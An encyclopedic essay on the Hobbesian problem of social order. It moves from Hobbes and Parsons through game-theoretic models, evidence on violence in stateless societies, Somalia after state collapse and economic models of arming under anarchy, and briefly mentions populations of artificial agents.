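# The problem of social order: how societies avoid Hobbesian anarchy, and what this implies for populations of artificial agents

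## What is the problem of social order?

The problem of social order is to explain why people who want different things, and who could often gain by force or fraud, manage to live and work together most of the time. Social order exists when people can predict one another's conduct and cooperate without constant fear. It is usually contrasted with anarchy, in which no higher authority makes people keep their agreements or leave one another's goods alone. Anarchy in this sense need not be chaotic, and a large part of the dispute is about whether it tends to become so.

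The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave the problem its best-known form in *Leviathan* (1651), published at the end of the English Civil War. He argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, and that they can leave it only by setting up such a power. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have responded to his argument ever since. The same problem arises for artificial agents (software systems that choose their own actions towards a goal) once many of them share resources and make agreements with one another.

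### Hobbes's argument

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery", starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Hobbes accepted that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he argued that the differences are too small to make anybody safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mental ability, since prudence is only experience and equal time gives everyone about the same amount of it. Much of his argument depends on this premise, because a person who was securely stronger than all the rest together would simply rule them.

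Hobbes argues that people who are equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. For example, a farmer who plants or builds must expect others to join forces and take what he has produced, and perhaps his life or liberty too. The successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one.

Someone who expects an attack and has nobody to call on for help protects himself best by what Hobbes called anticipation, which means mastering as many other people as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, while others would gladly live within modest bounds. But the modest cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, so they have to expand their power as well.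 A few aggressors, or even a well-founded suspicion that there are some, can therefore make peaceable people dangerous to each other.

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. They fight for reputation over trifles, such as a word, a smile or a different opinion, because each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself.

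Hobbes defined war as a period in which the willingness to fight is sufficiently known, whether or not anybody is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. In the passage that ends by calling life "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", most of the damage comes from this standing threat. Nobody invests in farming, sailing, building or study, because nobody can count on keeping what the work produces.

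As evidence, Hobbes asked readers to consider their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even against their own household, although laws and officers protect them. He also pointed to peoples in America who, he believed, had no government beyond small families, to how life degenerates in a civil war, and to kings, whom he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. The kings are an awkward example. They are permanently at war by his definition, yet he conceded that this does not produce the misery of the natural condition, because their forts and garrisons protect their subjects' industry. A state of war in his sense therefore does not always bring poverty, and how much it brings depends on whether people can still work in safety.

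### The sovereign, and the promise to obey him

Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to peace, and they can use reason to work out its terms. Hobbes called these terms laws of nature. The most important is that each person should give up his right to everything, but only if others do too, because anyone who disarms alone exposes himself to attack.

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explained why people in the natural condition cannot just agree to do this. If two parties promise each other something and neither performs immediately, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes such an agreement (a "covenant") void. Hobbes allowed that a promise might be strengthened by fear of the consequences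 of breaking it or by pride in not needing to break it, but he thought such pride too rare to rely on. Promises therefore have to rest on fear, which requires somebody to be afraid of.

Banding together does not solve it either. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes observed that a small band offers no security, since a slight addition of strength on the other side is enough to beat it and so invites attack. A large crowd in which everyone follows his own judgement is no better, because its members get in each other's way. They need a single will. Each person therefore covenants with every other to authorise all the actions of one man or one assembly, called the sovereign, on condition that the others do the same. The choice of sovereign need not be unanimous. Hobbes held in chapter 18 that those who voted against the majority's choice must also accept the sovereign's acts as their own. The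 sovereign then makes covenants safe by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking them.

People make the promise to obey in the state of nature, and what they promise (obedience, taxes, service in arms) lies in the future. By the rule of chapter 14, the promise should be void on reasonable suspicion until some power exists to enforce it. But that power consists only of the strength of people who obey, so the covenant and the sovereign each depend on the other. One could answer on Hobbes's behalf that he distinguished the transfer of a right from the delivery of the thing itself, so the right to command might pass at the moment of agreement even though the obedience comes later. This would establish who is entitled to give orders, but not that anyone will follow them.

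Two other replies in his text are more promising. One is that sovereigns also arise by conquest, when the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives. Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are binding, and here the conqueror already has the force to enforce them. But a conqueror needs an army, and the same question arises about what keeps the army loyal to him.

The other reply is in chapter 15, where Hobbes answers a "fool" who maintains that it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so pays. Hobbes restricted his answer to cases where the other party has already performed or where a power exists to compel performance. He argued that nobody can survive in the state of war without allies. If a person shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers, a group will accept him only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's mistakes. This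 argument relies on reputation and exclusion rather than on a sovereign. If it works, some agreements hold without a sovereign to enforce them, which weakens the case for an all-powerful one, but if it fails, people have very little reason to keep the covenant that founds the state.

### How the problem got its name

The phrase "the Hobbesian problem of order" comes from sociology. In *The Structure of Social Action*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1937) attacked the belief that a self-regulating mechanism turns each individual's pursuit of his own interest into the greatest possible satisfaction for everybody. He found this belief in extreme form in the Victorian writer Herbert Spencer. Parsons could use Hobbes against it because Hobbes had started from similar self-interested individuals and concluded that they would end up at war.

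Seyfert (2014), in *The Problem of Order and the Specter of Chaos*, quotes Parsons as saying that when two people want the same scarce thing, the result is "not order at all but chaos". Parsons added that a war of all against all may still be thoroughly regular, like the struggle for existence among animals, and that a scientist could study its laws. He called this factual order. The war is chaos only by the standard of normative order, in which rules and values guide people's conduct. Parsons wanted to explain normative order. He also thought Hobbes's successor John Locke was factually right that most societies would not fall apart if their governments broke down. Something besides fear of government must therefore be holding them together, and Parsons looked for it in shared norms.

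The argument was influential for a long time. Joas and Knöbl summarize its negative half as the claim that utilitarian thought had never explained stable social order without contradicting itself. According to *Nietzsche, Weber and the Devaluation of Politics*, scholars have often regarded the Hobbesian problem as the formative issue of classical sociology.

Some scholars dispute that this problem was Hobbes's own. The essay *Hobbes and sociology* denies that he ever asked why society is possible. It argues that he had a practical worry about one society, England, where old feudal ties had given way and civil war was approaching. Hobbes himself said that the controversies before the war prompted his political philosophy. On this reading, his state of nature is a thought experiment of the kind Galileo used when he ignored friction. Hobbes removes political authority from seventeenth-century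 England and considers how the people who remain, who already compete in markets and for status, would behave. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whom Seyfert cites, likewise called the state of nature "an abstraction from civilized society". Van Krieken (2003), in *Beyond the ‘Parsonian Problem of Order’*, drew on such criticisms to suggest naming the problem after Parsons instead. Filippov (2013), in *The other ‘Hobbes’ people’*, also holds that social theory took its picture of Hobbes from Parsons and the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies and overlooked a very different reading of him.

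The objection seems right about Parsons but only half right about Hobbes's text. Chapter 13 does use civil war to show what life without a common power would be like. But the same page also cites America, the rivalry of kings and the reader's locked chests, which Hobbes would hardly have needed if his conclusion held only for England. The objection still matters because a country whose government has just collapsed differs from a people that never had one. The country's inhabitants keep the weapons, grudges and expectations they acquired under the old government, so evidence about them may be a poor guide to people without such a history.

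### Coordination and cooperation

Hobbes's question contains two problems that are easy to confuse. In a coordination problem, people want their choices to match, even if they disagree about which outcome is best, but each has to guess what the others will do. In a cooperation problem, everyone would be better off if they all kept to some course of action, but each gains by departing from it while the others keep to it.

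Both problems appear in *Leviathan*, though Hobbes did not use these names. In chapter 17 he asked why people cannot live sociably without government, as bees and ants do. One of his answers was that among such creatures the common good is the same as the private good, so each serves the others by serving itself. Among people the two goods differ, which creates a cooperation problem. Hobbes also wrote that a crowd with divided opinions cannot defend itself even against a common enemy. This is a coordination problem, because every member wants the defence and only their plans conflict.

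Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference exact. A game specifies the players, their available choices, and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be very bad for every player. The table gives one player's payoffs in three two-player games, and the other player's payoffs are the mirror image. "Peaceful" means keeping an agreement or giving way, and the last column ignores random choices.

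| Game | Both peaceful | Only you peaceful | Only the other peaceful | Neither peaceful | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Neither peaceful |
| Assurance game | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both peaceful, or neither |
| Hawk-dove | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 | One peaceful, the other not |

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a cooperation problem. Two players each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it ("defect"). If the other player keeps it, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for keeping it. If the other defects, a player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for keeping it. Defecting is better either way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Talking beforehand doesn't help unless it changes these payoffs. Hobbes's sovereign changes them by punishing defection. A player can gain at most 2 by defecting (5 instead of 3), so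 a penalty of more than 2 that is certain to be applied makes it better to keep the agreement whatever the other player does. Hobbes makes the same point when he says that the punishment must exceed the benefit of the breach.

A pure coordination game poses a different problem. Two drivers meet on a road with no rule about sides. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. Both-left and both-right are equilibria, and once either is established it needs no enforcement, because a driver who deviates lowers his own payoff. But at the start, neither driver has a reason to expect the other to choose left rather than right. If each tosses a coin, they match half the time and average 0.5.

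The assurance game lies between these two and perhaps fits Hobbes's modest people best. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that attacking a peaceful partner yields 2 instead of 5, so nobody wants to exploit anybody. Mutual peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, and which one people reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability that the other player is peaceful. Peace yields 3*p* on average, while attack yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so peace is better only if *p* is above one half. Two people who both prefer peace will therefore fight out of distrust alone, without greed or glory, if each thinks the other more likely than not to attack.

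Hawk-dove models a quarrel over a single good. Suppose the good is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 6 through injury. Two doves share the good and get 2 each. A hawk takes all 4 from a dove, who gets nothing but is unhurt. Two hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning, and average (4 − 6)/2 = −1. The best reply to a hawk is to be a dove and the best reply to a dove is to be a hawk, so in equilibrium one player takes the good and the other yields. Each would rather be the taker, and nothing in the game determines which one will be. If nothing distinguishes the players, the remaining equilibrium is a random one in which each plays hawk with probability 4/6, or two thirds. They then fight in four meetings out of nine and average only 0.67, a third of what two doves get. A rule about who yields, such as respect for whoever was there first, would end the fighting. If the good is worth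 8 and the injury is unchanged, two doves get 4 each, a hawk gets 8 against a dove, who gets 0, and two hawks average 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Much of social order involves more than two people, and the usual model for this is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players, including the one who gave it. A player who contributes *g* tokens when the whole group contributes *G* ends with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*. Each token contributed produces 1.6 for the group but returns only 0.4 to its giver, who loses 0.6. If all four give everything, each ends with 32, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth, a free rider, gets 44. A free rider is someone who benefits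 from what others provide without contributing. Since a player loses 0.6 on every token he gives, whatever the others do, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. National defence and Hobbes's sovereign have this structure, because everyone enjoys the peace whether or not he helped to pay for it.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, turns the same problem round. Many people can draw on it, it is hard to keep any of them out, and overuse destroys it. Suppose that each extra fish is worth 1 to whoever lands it and costs every one of four fishers 0.4 in future catch. The one who lands it gains 0.6 and the group as a whole loses 0.6, so each keeps fishing and the stock runs down. (In a real fishery the damage per fish would rise as the stock shrank.)

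All these results assume that the players meet only once and that the payoffs include everything they care about. Someone who would feel ashamed to cheat values cheating at less than 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and players who will meet again tomorrow also have future payoffs to consider. Most answers to Hobbes relax one of these assumptions or add someone who can punish.

The article *Normative Methodology* sorts social theories into conflict, exchange, shared-value and coordination theories, and the main answers to the problem of social order divide in roughly the same way. Theories of coercion hold that people keep the peace because someone strong enough will hurt them if they do not, and the article treats coercion as indispensable in any society of moderate size. Theories of mutual advantage hold that people who expect to deal with each other again keep their agreements because future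 dealings are worth more than one successful fraud. Shared-value theories, including Parsons's, hold that people have internalized the rules and mostly do not want to break them. Coordination theories hold that people follow a rule because they expect everyone else to follow it, and that once everyone expects this, no one gains by deviating alone.

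## How violent and poor is life without a state?

Hobbes's picture of life without government is partly a factual claim. If he was right, people without a state should die by violence far more often than people with one, and they should be poorer because they cannot count on keeping what they make. Archaeologists have looked for signs of violence in ancient skeletons, some of which have stone points lodged in the bone. Anthropologists have collected accounts of killings among peoples who lived without a state until recently. The collapse of a state offers another test, because one can compare the country before and after.

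### The high estimates

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), Lawrence Keeley argued that war was everywhere among peoples without states and that archaeologists had played it down. *Pinker's List* (Ferguson 2013) reports that Keeley graphed the percentage of deaths from war in nine archaeological cases. Keeley allowed for killings that leave no trace on a skeleton and concluded that war probably caused from about 7 percent to as much as 40 percent of all deaths.

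In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2009) examined whether war among early humans was deadly enough to favour the evolution of self-sacrifice for the group. He reviewed 34 sources on hunter-gatherers and kept 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic ones, the latter based on first-hand descriptions of living peoples. He counted as war any event in which several members of one group set out to harm members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings. On average, war caused 14 percent of adult deaths in each set. The archaeological figures range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a cemetery in Nubia, and the ethnographic ones from 4 percent among the Anbara of northern Australia to 30 percent among the Ache of Paraguay. Eight of the 15 archaeological figures are 8 percent or lower, so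 a few very violent sites raise the average considerably.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had earlier written that "Hobbes was right, Rousseau was wrong", brought these numbers to a wide public in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In his 21 prehistoric cases, war caused an average of 15 percent of deaths, which he contrasted with much lower figures for modern states. But he took the cases from Keeley and Bowles, whose own lists partly overlap, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

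### Share of deaths and yearly risk

All these figures are violent deaths as a percentage of all deaths, so they also depend on how many people die of other causes. This makes them an awkward measure of how dangerous a place is. In *Violence Before Agriculture*, a report for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Thomson and Halstead prefer the number of violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. The median is 124 among the foraging peoples they consider most like those who lived before farming. For deaths from all causes, they use 3,001 per 100,000 per year, the median of five foraging societies. The table compares these figures with those for an invented modern country at war.

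| Society | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | All deaths per 100,000 a year | Violent share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 124 | 3,001 | 4.1% |
| Modern country at war (invented) | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |

Although the modern country looks nearly twice as violent as the foragers when measured by the share of deaths caused by violence, a forager is about twice as likely to die violently in any given year. In a population whose size and age structure stay constant, the share is the chance that a person's life will end in violence, and people who live longer have more years in which that can happen. But Hobbes was writing about a danger that people live with from day to day, which the yearly rate measures better.

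If 15 percent of forager deaths were violent, as Pinker estimates, the foragers' overall mortality would imply about 450 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, between three and four times the median of 124. Thomson and Halstead conclude that his estimate is much too high for people before agriculture. But they still put the median forager rate at about 1.7 times that of the twentieth century, including its wars, and they think the pre-agricultural rate was at least 13 times that of 2000 to 2019. They say better medical care may explain much of the gap with the twentieth century, because doctors now save people whose wounds would have killed a forager.

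### Disputes over the sample

Much of the criticism concerns which graves and peoples the high estimates include. Ferguson, an anthropologist who doubts that war is ancient and universal, examined each of the 21 cases on Pinker's list. One has no violent deaths, and he rejects six more, including one with a single victim, which is too few to show that there was a war. He accepts the rest as real episodes of killing but argues that they are an unusually bloody selection.

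Ferguson's treatment of the Nubian cemetery Jebel Sahaba, or Site 117, shows how much can depend on one excavation. The excavators found stone pieces in or close to 24 of 59 skeletons, which would mean that 40.7 percent died violently if every piece was part of a weapon. (Bowles's higher figure counts adults only.) Yet 97 of the pieces were unworked chips and flakes, which archaeologists would normally class as waste, and some lay inside skulls with no entry wound. A specialist in ancient bones counted only 4 violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, or 9.8 percent. The original excavator suggested that the cemetery may have been reserved for people who died violently, since a similar one across the Nile had 39 skeletons and only one likely victim. Ferguson still regards Site 117 as good evidence of very early war, but he argues that no other site as old is nearly as violent.

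The average rate of violent death also depends on how the sites are weighted. Gobero had about 200 skeletons and no sign of violent death. If Jebel Sahaba and Gobero count equally, their average is 20 percent. If every skeleton counts equally, the average is 24 out of 259, or 9 percent.

Skeletons can also understate violence, because a spear in the stomach may never touch bone. Thomson and Halstead tried to correct for this but admit that the correction involved a good deal of guesswork. Their data also include few skeletons from most of the human past. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, but only 154 of their 13,732 pre-agricultural skeletons are more than 14,000 years old. With so little evidence for some 95 percent of that time, it would be unwise to be confident that violence was either common or rare.

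The ethnographic cases have a different problem, because recent foragers live in a world of farmers and states. Thomson and Halstead report that most war deaths among the Ache, and among the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia, came in conflicts with people from state societies who were moving onto their land. Excluding these two peoples from Bowles's eight lowers the average of his ethnographic figures from 14 to 11 percent. Another of the eight, the Agta of the Philippines, got a substantial part of their food by trading with farmers.

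Some anthropologists argued that expanding states caused much of the warfare that observers recorded among tribes. Gat (2015) rejects this "tribal zone" theory. He points out that most of its proponents knew of extensive and vicious warfare that predated any contact with states, and he defends estimates that violence killed up to 15 percent of adults. Recent foragers could also be more peaceful than ancient ones were, because most of them live in deserts, rainforests and other places that farmers did not want. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe, whom Thomson and Halstead quote, argues that ancient foragers on richer land would have lived closer together and had more to fight over. He identified ten foraging societies in New Guinea that seem to have been considerably more violent than the nomadic foragers other researchers rely on. Their average population density was more than six times as high.

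The largest distortion probably comes from mixing foragers with farmers. In Pinker's figures for recent peoples, violence caused 14 percent of deaths among hunter-gatherers but 24.5 percent among tribes that lived at least partly by farming. Thomson and Halstead also conclude that farming increased lethal violence, probably through more war between groups. Nomads store no food and have no fixed homes, so a threatened band can leave, whereas a farmer who leaves loses his crop. Hobbes's example of the man who plants and builds and must then expect invaders therefore fits stateless farmers better than foragers.

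### Who killed whom, and why

In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined every killing they could find, which avoided the argument over what counts as war. They took 21 nomadic foraging societies from a standard sample drawn up by other researchers, read the earliest good descriptions of each, and listed 148 lethal events. In 55 percent of the events with clear information, one person killed one other. Thirty-six percent took place within the local band, and in 85 percent the killer and victim belonged to the same society. Ten of the 21 societies had no recorded killings by more than one person, and three had no recorded killings of any kind.

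The Tiwi of Australia account for 69 of the 148 events and 38 of the 50 disputes between groups. In the other twenty societies, only about 15 percent of killings arose from disputes between groups. The usual motives were personal, such as rivalry over a woman, revenge for an earlier killing, or an insult. Very few killings were over resources.

Fry and Söderberg take this as evidence against the view that war is an old habit of our species. Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that he had been answering a different question. The distinction between war and murder matters less for Hobbes than it does in that dispute, because his war of every man against every man includes killings by a jealous neighbour as well as by a raiding party. Killings over revenge and insult also fit two of his three causes of quarrel, distrust and glory, but the shortage of killings over resources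 is a poorer fit for the third, competition. Fry and Söderberg's study counts killings without relating them to the number of people or the years of observation, so it provides a lot of evidence about the kind of violence but very little about how likely anyone was to suffer it.

The essay *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* drew on this study and an earlier one by Fry, but its writer became less sure of both after learning of a 2025 critique by the anthropologist Luke Glowacki.

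### An estimate from other mammals

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of the same species caused 0.3 percent of deaths. Closely related species tended to have similar percentages, so a human percentage can be predicted from the position of humans on the mammal family tree. The prediction was 2 percent, several times the mammal average, because primates are a fairly violent branch and because social and territorial species kill more of their own.

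This prediction is based on related species, which can mislead (chimpanzees and bonobos differ sharply), so Gómez and colleagues compared it with records from more than 600 human populations. Prehistoric bands and tribes did not differ measurably from the predicted 2 percent. Recent bands and tribes were above it, as were chiefdoms, and state societies were below it. Gómez and colleagues think their prehistoric result is lower than earlier ones because they included more populations and gave larger samples more weight. Ferguson, writing in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, welcomed the result as drastically different from the usual 15 to 25 percent. Thomson and Halstead nevertheless think that people before agriculture were significantly more violent than 2 percent implies. Rates varied widely within each period, so the lack of a measurable difference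 from 2 percent is weak evidence that the true figure was 2 percent.

When Gómez and colleagues sorted the records by date, they found that violence was above the predicted level in most historic periods and fell markedly only in the modern and contemporary ages. A single period can contain both states and stateless peoples, but the pattern suggests that the arrival of states alone did not bring modern levels of safety.

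Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, observes that the debate over whether our ancestors were peaceful or warlike is so heated because many people assume the answer would reveal something important about human nature now. Hobbes's argument does not require warlike ancestors or an inherited taste for killing. In it, people with quite modest wishes fight because of the situation they are in.

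### Does size explain the difference?

States are also much larger than bands, and size alone might explain why a smaller share of their people die in war. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) model the number of fighters in a society as proportional to a power of its population, and casualties as proportional to a power of the number of fighters. If the first exponent is below 1, the number of fighters grows more slowly than the population. With an invented exponent of 0.75, a band of 100 has about 32 fighters, or 32 percent of its people, while a country of a million has about 31,600, or 3 percent. After allowing for scale and for the greater variation among small societies, they found no significant difference between small-scale societies and contemporary states at war, either in how many people fought or in how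 deadly the fighting was.

Pinker had already answered a similar study by Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, which compared chimpanzee communities and 24 nonstate societies with the countries that fought the two world wars. He told Science News, in *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* (2017), that "for an average person, life was far more dangerous in nonstate societies." That seems right, since someone who wants to stay alive cares more about the size of the risk than its cause. But the scaling argument weakens the inference from "people in states are safer" to "government makes them safer". A Hobbesian could reply that populations may grow large because government lets a million people live together without splitting into hostile bands. If so, holding population size constant removes part of government's effect from the comparison. This is hard to settle from such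 data because hardly any population of millions has lived without a state.

### Somalia before and after 1991

Somalia is an exception. Civil war began there in 1988, the government fell in 1991, and for many years afterwards various groups claimed authority over parts of the country. Powell (2008), in *Somalia after state collapse*, treats this as a rare chance to test Hobbes's prediction and the milder prediction of standard economics that many public goods would not be provided.

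*Better off stateless*, by the economist Peter Leeson (2007), compared the last years of the Somali state with a period more than a decade later and found unambiguous improvement in 14 of 18 development indicators. The changes below are Leeson's, as reproduced in the blog post *Improving lot of Somalia* (bethyada, 2010) and the forum post *It's better in Somalia!*, with the last two rows from the blogger alrenous (2010).

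| Indicator | Change from 1985–1990 to 2000–2005 |
|---|---|
| Income per head (GDP, adjusted for prices) | Fell from $836 to $600 |
| Life expectancy | Rose from 46.0 to 48.5 years |
| Infant mortality | Improved by 24% |
| Maternal mortality | Fell by over 30% |
| Infants with low birth weight | Fell by more than 15 percentage points |
| Access to health facilities | Rose by more than 25 points |
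| Access to sanitation | Rose by 8 points |
| Extreme poverty | Fell by nearly 20 points |
| One-year-olds immunised against tuberculosis | Rose by nearly 20 points |
| One-year-olds immunised against measles | Rose from 30% to 40% |
| Literacy and schooling | Fell |
| Physicians, radios, televisions and telephones | Rose |

Income fell by 28 percent on these figures, and Leeson marked the meaning of this change as unclear. The fall seems inconsistent with the large drop in extreme poverty. Both could be true if the lost income had never reached the poor, but the two sets of surveys may also have measured different things. Leeson had to combine figures from several international agencies, and reliable data on Somalia were scarce in both periods.

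The fallen government was also very bad, which is part of Leeson's argument. He says an unchecked state can prey on its subjects until they are worse off than they would be with no state, and he thinks Somalia's did. His comparison therefore shows at most that anarchy can be better than one particular dictatorship. A Hobbesian would answer that a country in civil war since 1988 no longer had a common power, so the "before" years already include some of what Hobbes feared. The "after" years also make anarchy look better, because they leave out the fighting and famine that followed the collapse in the early 1990s.

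Somalia also benefited from countries with working states, through money sent home by Somalis abroad and aid from foreign agencies. Vaccination is the clearest example, since the vaccines came from abroad. Health was improving in many poor countries during these years, so some of Somalia's gains might have come under any regime. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these influences from the effect of having no government. The table has no count of violent deaths, so it helps show whether life was poor and short but not whether it was dangerous.

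### Solitary, poor and short

Hobbes was wrong that life without a state is solitary. The foragers in these studies lived in bands and had relatives in neighbouring bands, which Fry and Söderberg think reduces hostility between bands. They also had rules. Outsiders often had to ask permission before using a band's land, and some groups executed their own members. Many quarrels ended when one side moved away, though this works only where people have plenty of room and few possessions.

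The need to carry everything they own explains nomadic foragers' poverty more simply than insecurity does. Some stateless people put great effort into things they could have lost. At Sungir in Russia, about 32,000 years ago, mourners buried three people with some 9,000 ivory beads that would each have taken about an hour to carve. The beads are hard to reconcile with Hobbes's view that there could be no arts in the natural condition.

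Hobbes was right that life was short, but violence was not the main reason. A yearly death rate of 3,001 per 100,000 corresponds to a life expectancy of about 33 years in a stable population. On Thomson and Halstead's median figures, violence caused about 4 of every 100 deaths, so a sovereign who prevented every killing would have lengthened the average life only slightly.

A moderate version of Hobbes's claim about the danger of violent death survives. Our World in Data's *Data review* concludes that violence was on average significantly higher in stateless societies than in modern states, and most of the critics' corrections reduce this gap without closing it. But the review also stresses that stateless societies differed widely, and Thomson and Halstead think the differences may reach orders of magnitude. The absence of a state cannot by itself explain why some of these societies had so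 much more killing than others.

Death counts also miss part of what Hobbes meant by war, which was a known willingness to fight, whether or not anyone fought. A people with few killings may be at peace, or they may be so afraid of each other that they keep apart and lose whatever they could have gained by meeting.

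## When does anarchy hold together, and what does it waste?

Neighbours who never fight can still lose a great deal to the threat of force, because the time they spend on weapons, walls and keeping watch produces nothing they can consume. Economists calculate this loss by assuming that each party under anarchy divides its resources between producing things and preparing to fight over them, then working out the equilibrium. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer started much of this work in the late 1980s. His models also give conditions under which an anarchy lasts, and experimenters have since studied how people behave in small anarchies set up in the laboratory.

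### Guns and butter

Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out the basic model for two countries, though it fits any two parties with no authority above them. Country *i* has resources Rᵢ, which it turns into guns (Gᵢ) or butter (Bᵢ), where butter stands for everything people consume. One unit of resources makes either one gun or βᵢ units of butter, so βᵢ measures how productive the country is:

Rᵢ = Gᵢ + Bᵢ/βᵢ

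Nobody in the model wants guns for their own sake. They matter because all the butter, whoever made it, goes to whoever can take it. A formula called the contest success function turns the two stocks of guns into a result. In its most common form, country 1 has the following chance of winning everything:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

If neither country minds risk, p₁ can also be the first country's share of the butter when the two divide it without a fight. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of fighting, or how strongly a lead in guns turns into a lead in winnings. A country with twice as many guns as its rival gets 59 percent of the butter when *m* is 0.5, 67 percent when it is 1, and 89 percent when it is 3. Skaperdas suggests that *m* was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of the Middle Ages.

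Each country goes on adding guns until the last one costs as much as it brings in. An extra gun raises the country's share of all the butter there is. But the same resources would have made βᵢ units of butter, of which the country would have kept its share pᵢ. For country 1, the balance between the two is

(∂p₁/∂G₁) × (B₁ + B₂) = p₁β₁

with the gain from one more gun on the left and the loss on the right. Now let the countries be identical, with resources R and a productivity of 1. They choose the same number of guns G, so each has a share of one half, one more gun adds *m*/4G to that share, and the total butter is 2(R − G). The condition becomes *m*(R − G)/2G = 1/2, which gives

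G = R × *m*/(1 + *m*)

The two countries therefore spend a third of their resources on guns if *m* is 0.5, half if it is 1, and two thirds if it is 2.

With 100 units of resources each and *m* at 1, each country makes 50 guns and consumes 50 units of butter. If neither had armed, they would have split the butter in the same way but consumed 100 units each, so arming wastes half of their resources even without any fighting. Agreeing to disarm is not enough to prevent this. Suppose they promise to stop at 10 guns each, which would leave them 90 units of butter apiece. A country that secretly builds 35 guns will get 78 percent of the remaining 155 units, or about 121, while its partner gets 34. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each side chooses the size of its arsenal.

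### Why the poorer producer may be the stronger party

A productive country gives up more butter for each gun it makes than an unproductive one does, so in the basic model the less productive country arms more and takes the larger share. Suppose both countries have 100 units of resources and *m* is 1, but country 1 makes four units of butter from each unit of resources while country 2 makes only one. Country 1 then builds about 42 guns and country 2 about 83. Country 1 produces 233 of the 250 units of butter but ends up with only 83, and country 2 gets the other 167.

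Skaperdas connects this with the many times tribal federations from Central Asia conquered richer settled peoples, from the Roman empires to China. The Arab historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests, in which hardy warriors overrun a productive society, grow soft in it, and fall to the next wave. But Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally. Under other assumptions about production, the less productive side need not be stronger, although higher productivity still tends to reduce a country's power. He also cites work by Francisco Gonzalez on when a country would refuse a better technology, even a free one, because it would end up with less to consume. The example above does not meet those conditions, since Country 1 keeps 83 units with its high productivity and would keep only 50 if it were as unproductive as its rival.

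Resources matter little in this model. If two countries are equally productive but one has 150 units and the other 100, they build the same number of guns and divide the butter equally, so the poorer one gains at the richer one's expense. This is an example of what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. It requires that the poorer country have enough resources to build the guns, and that both countries be indifferent to risk and produce the same kind of goods. Skaperdas reports that if any of these conditions fails, a country with more resources generally has more power too.

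### Settling, and when not to

Armed parties have good reasons to reach a settlement. War destroys some of what they are fighting over. It is also a gamble, and most people would rather have half for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. A war over land can also leave the winner with more fields than its people can work, while the loser has too few. Skaperdas shows that in each of these cases both sides do better by dividing the goods in proportion to their chances of winning. The threat of war then enforces the bargain. Hobbes's heavily armed kings seem to be in roughly this position.

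However, a settlement does not always reduce arming. Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 100, *m* is 1, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If they expect to fight, each spends 20 on guns and ends with 40 − 20 = 20 on average. If they expect to divide the resource in proportion to their guns, each spends 25, because there is more to win, and ends with 50 − 25 = 25. The settlement leaves them better off but more heavily armed. They would do better still under a rule that split the 20 a war would destroy equally and divided only the other 80 in proportion to guns. Each would then spend 20 and end with 40 + 10 − 20 = 30. Skaperdas concludes that norms against using threats can save resources without changing the balance of power, so anarchies with the same weapons may differ a good deal in how much they waste.

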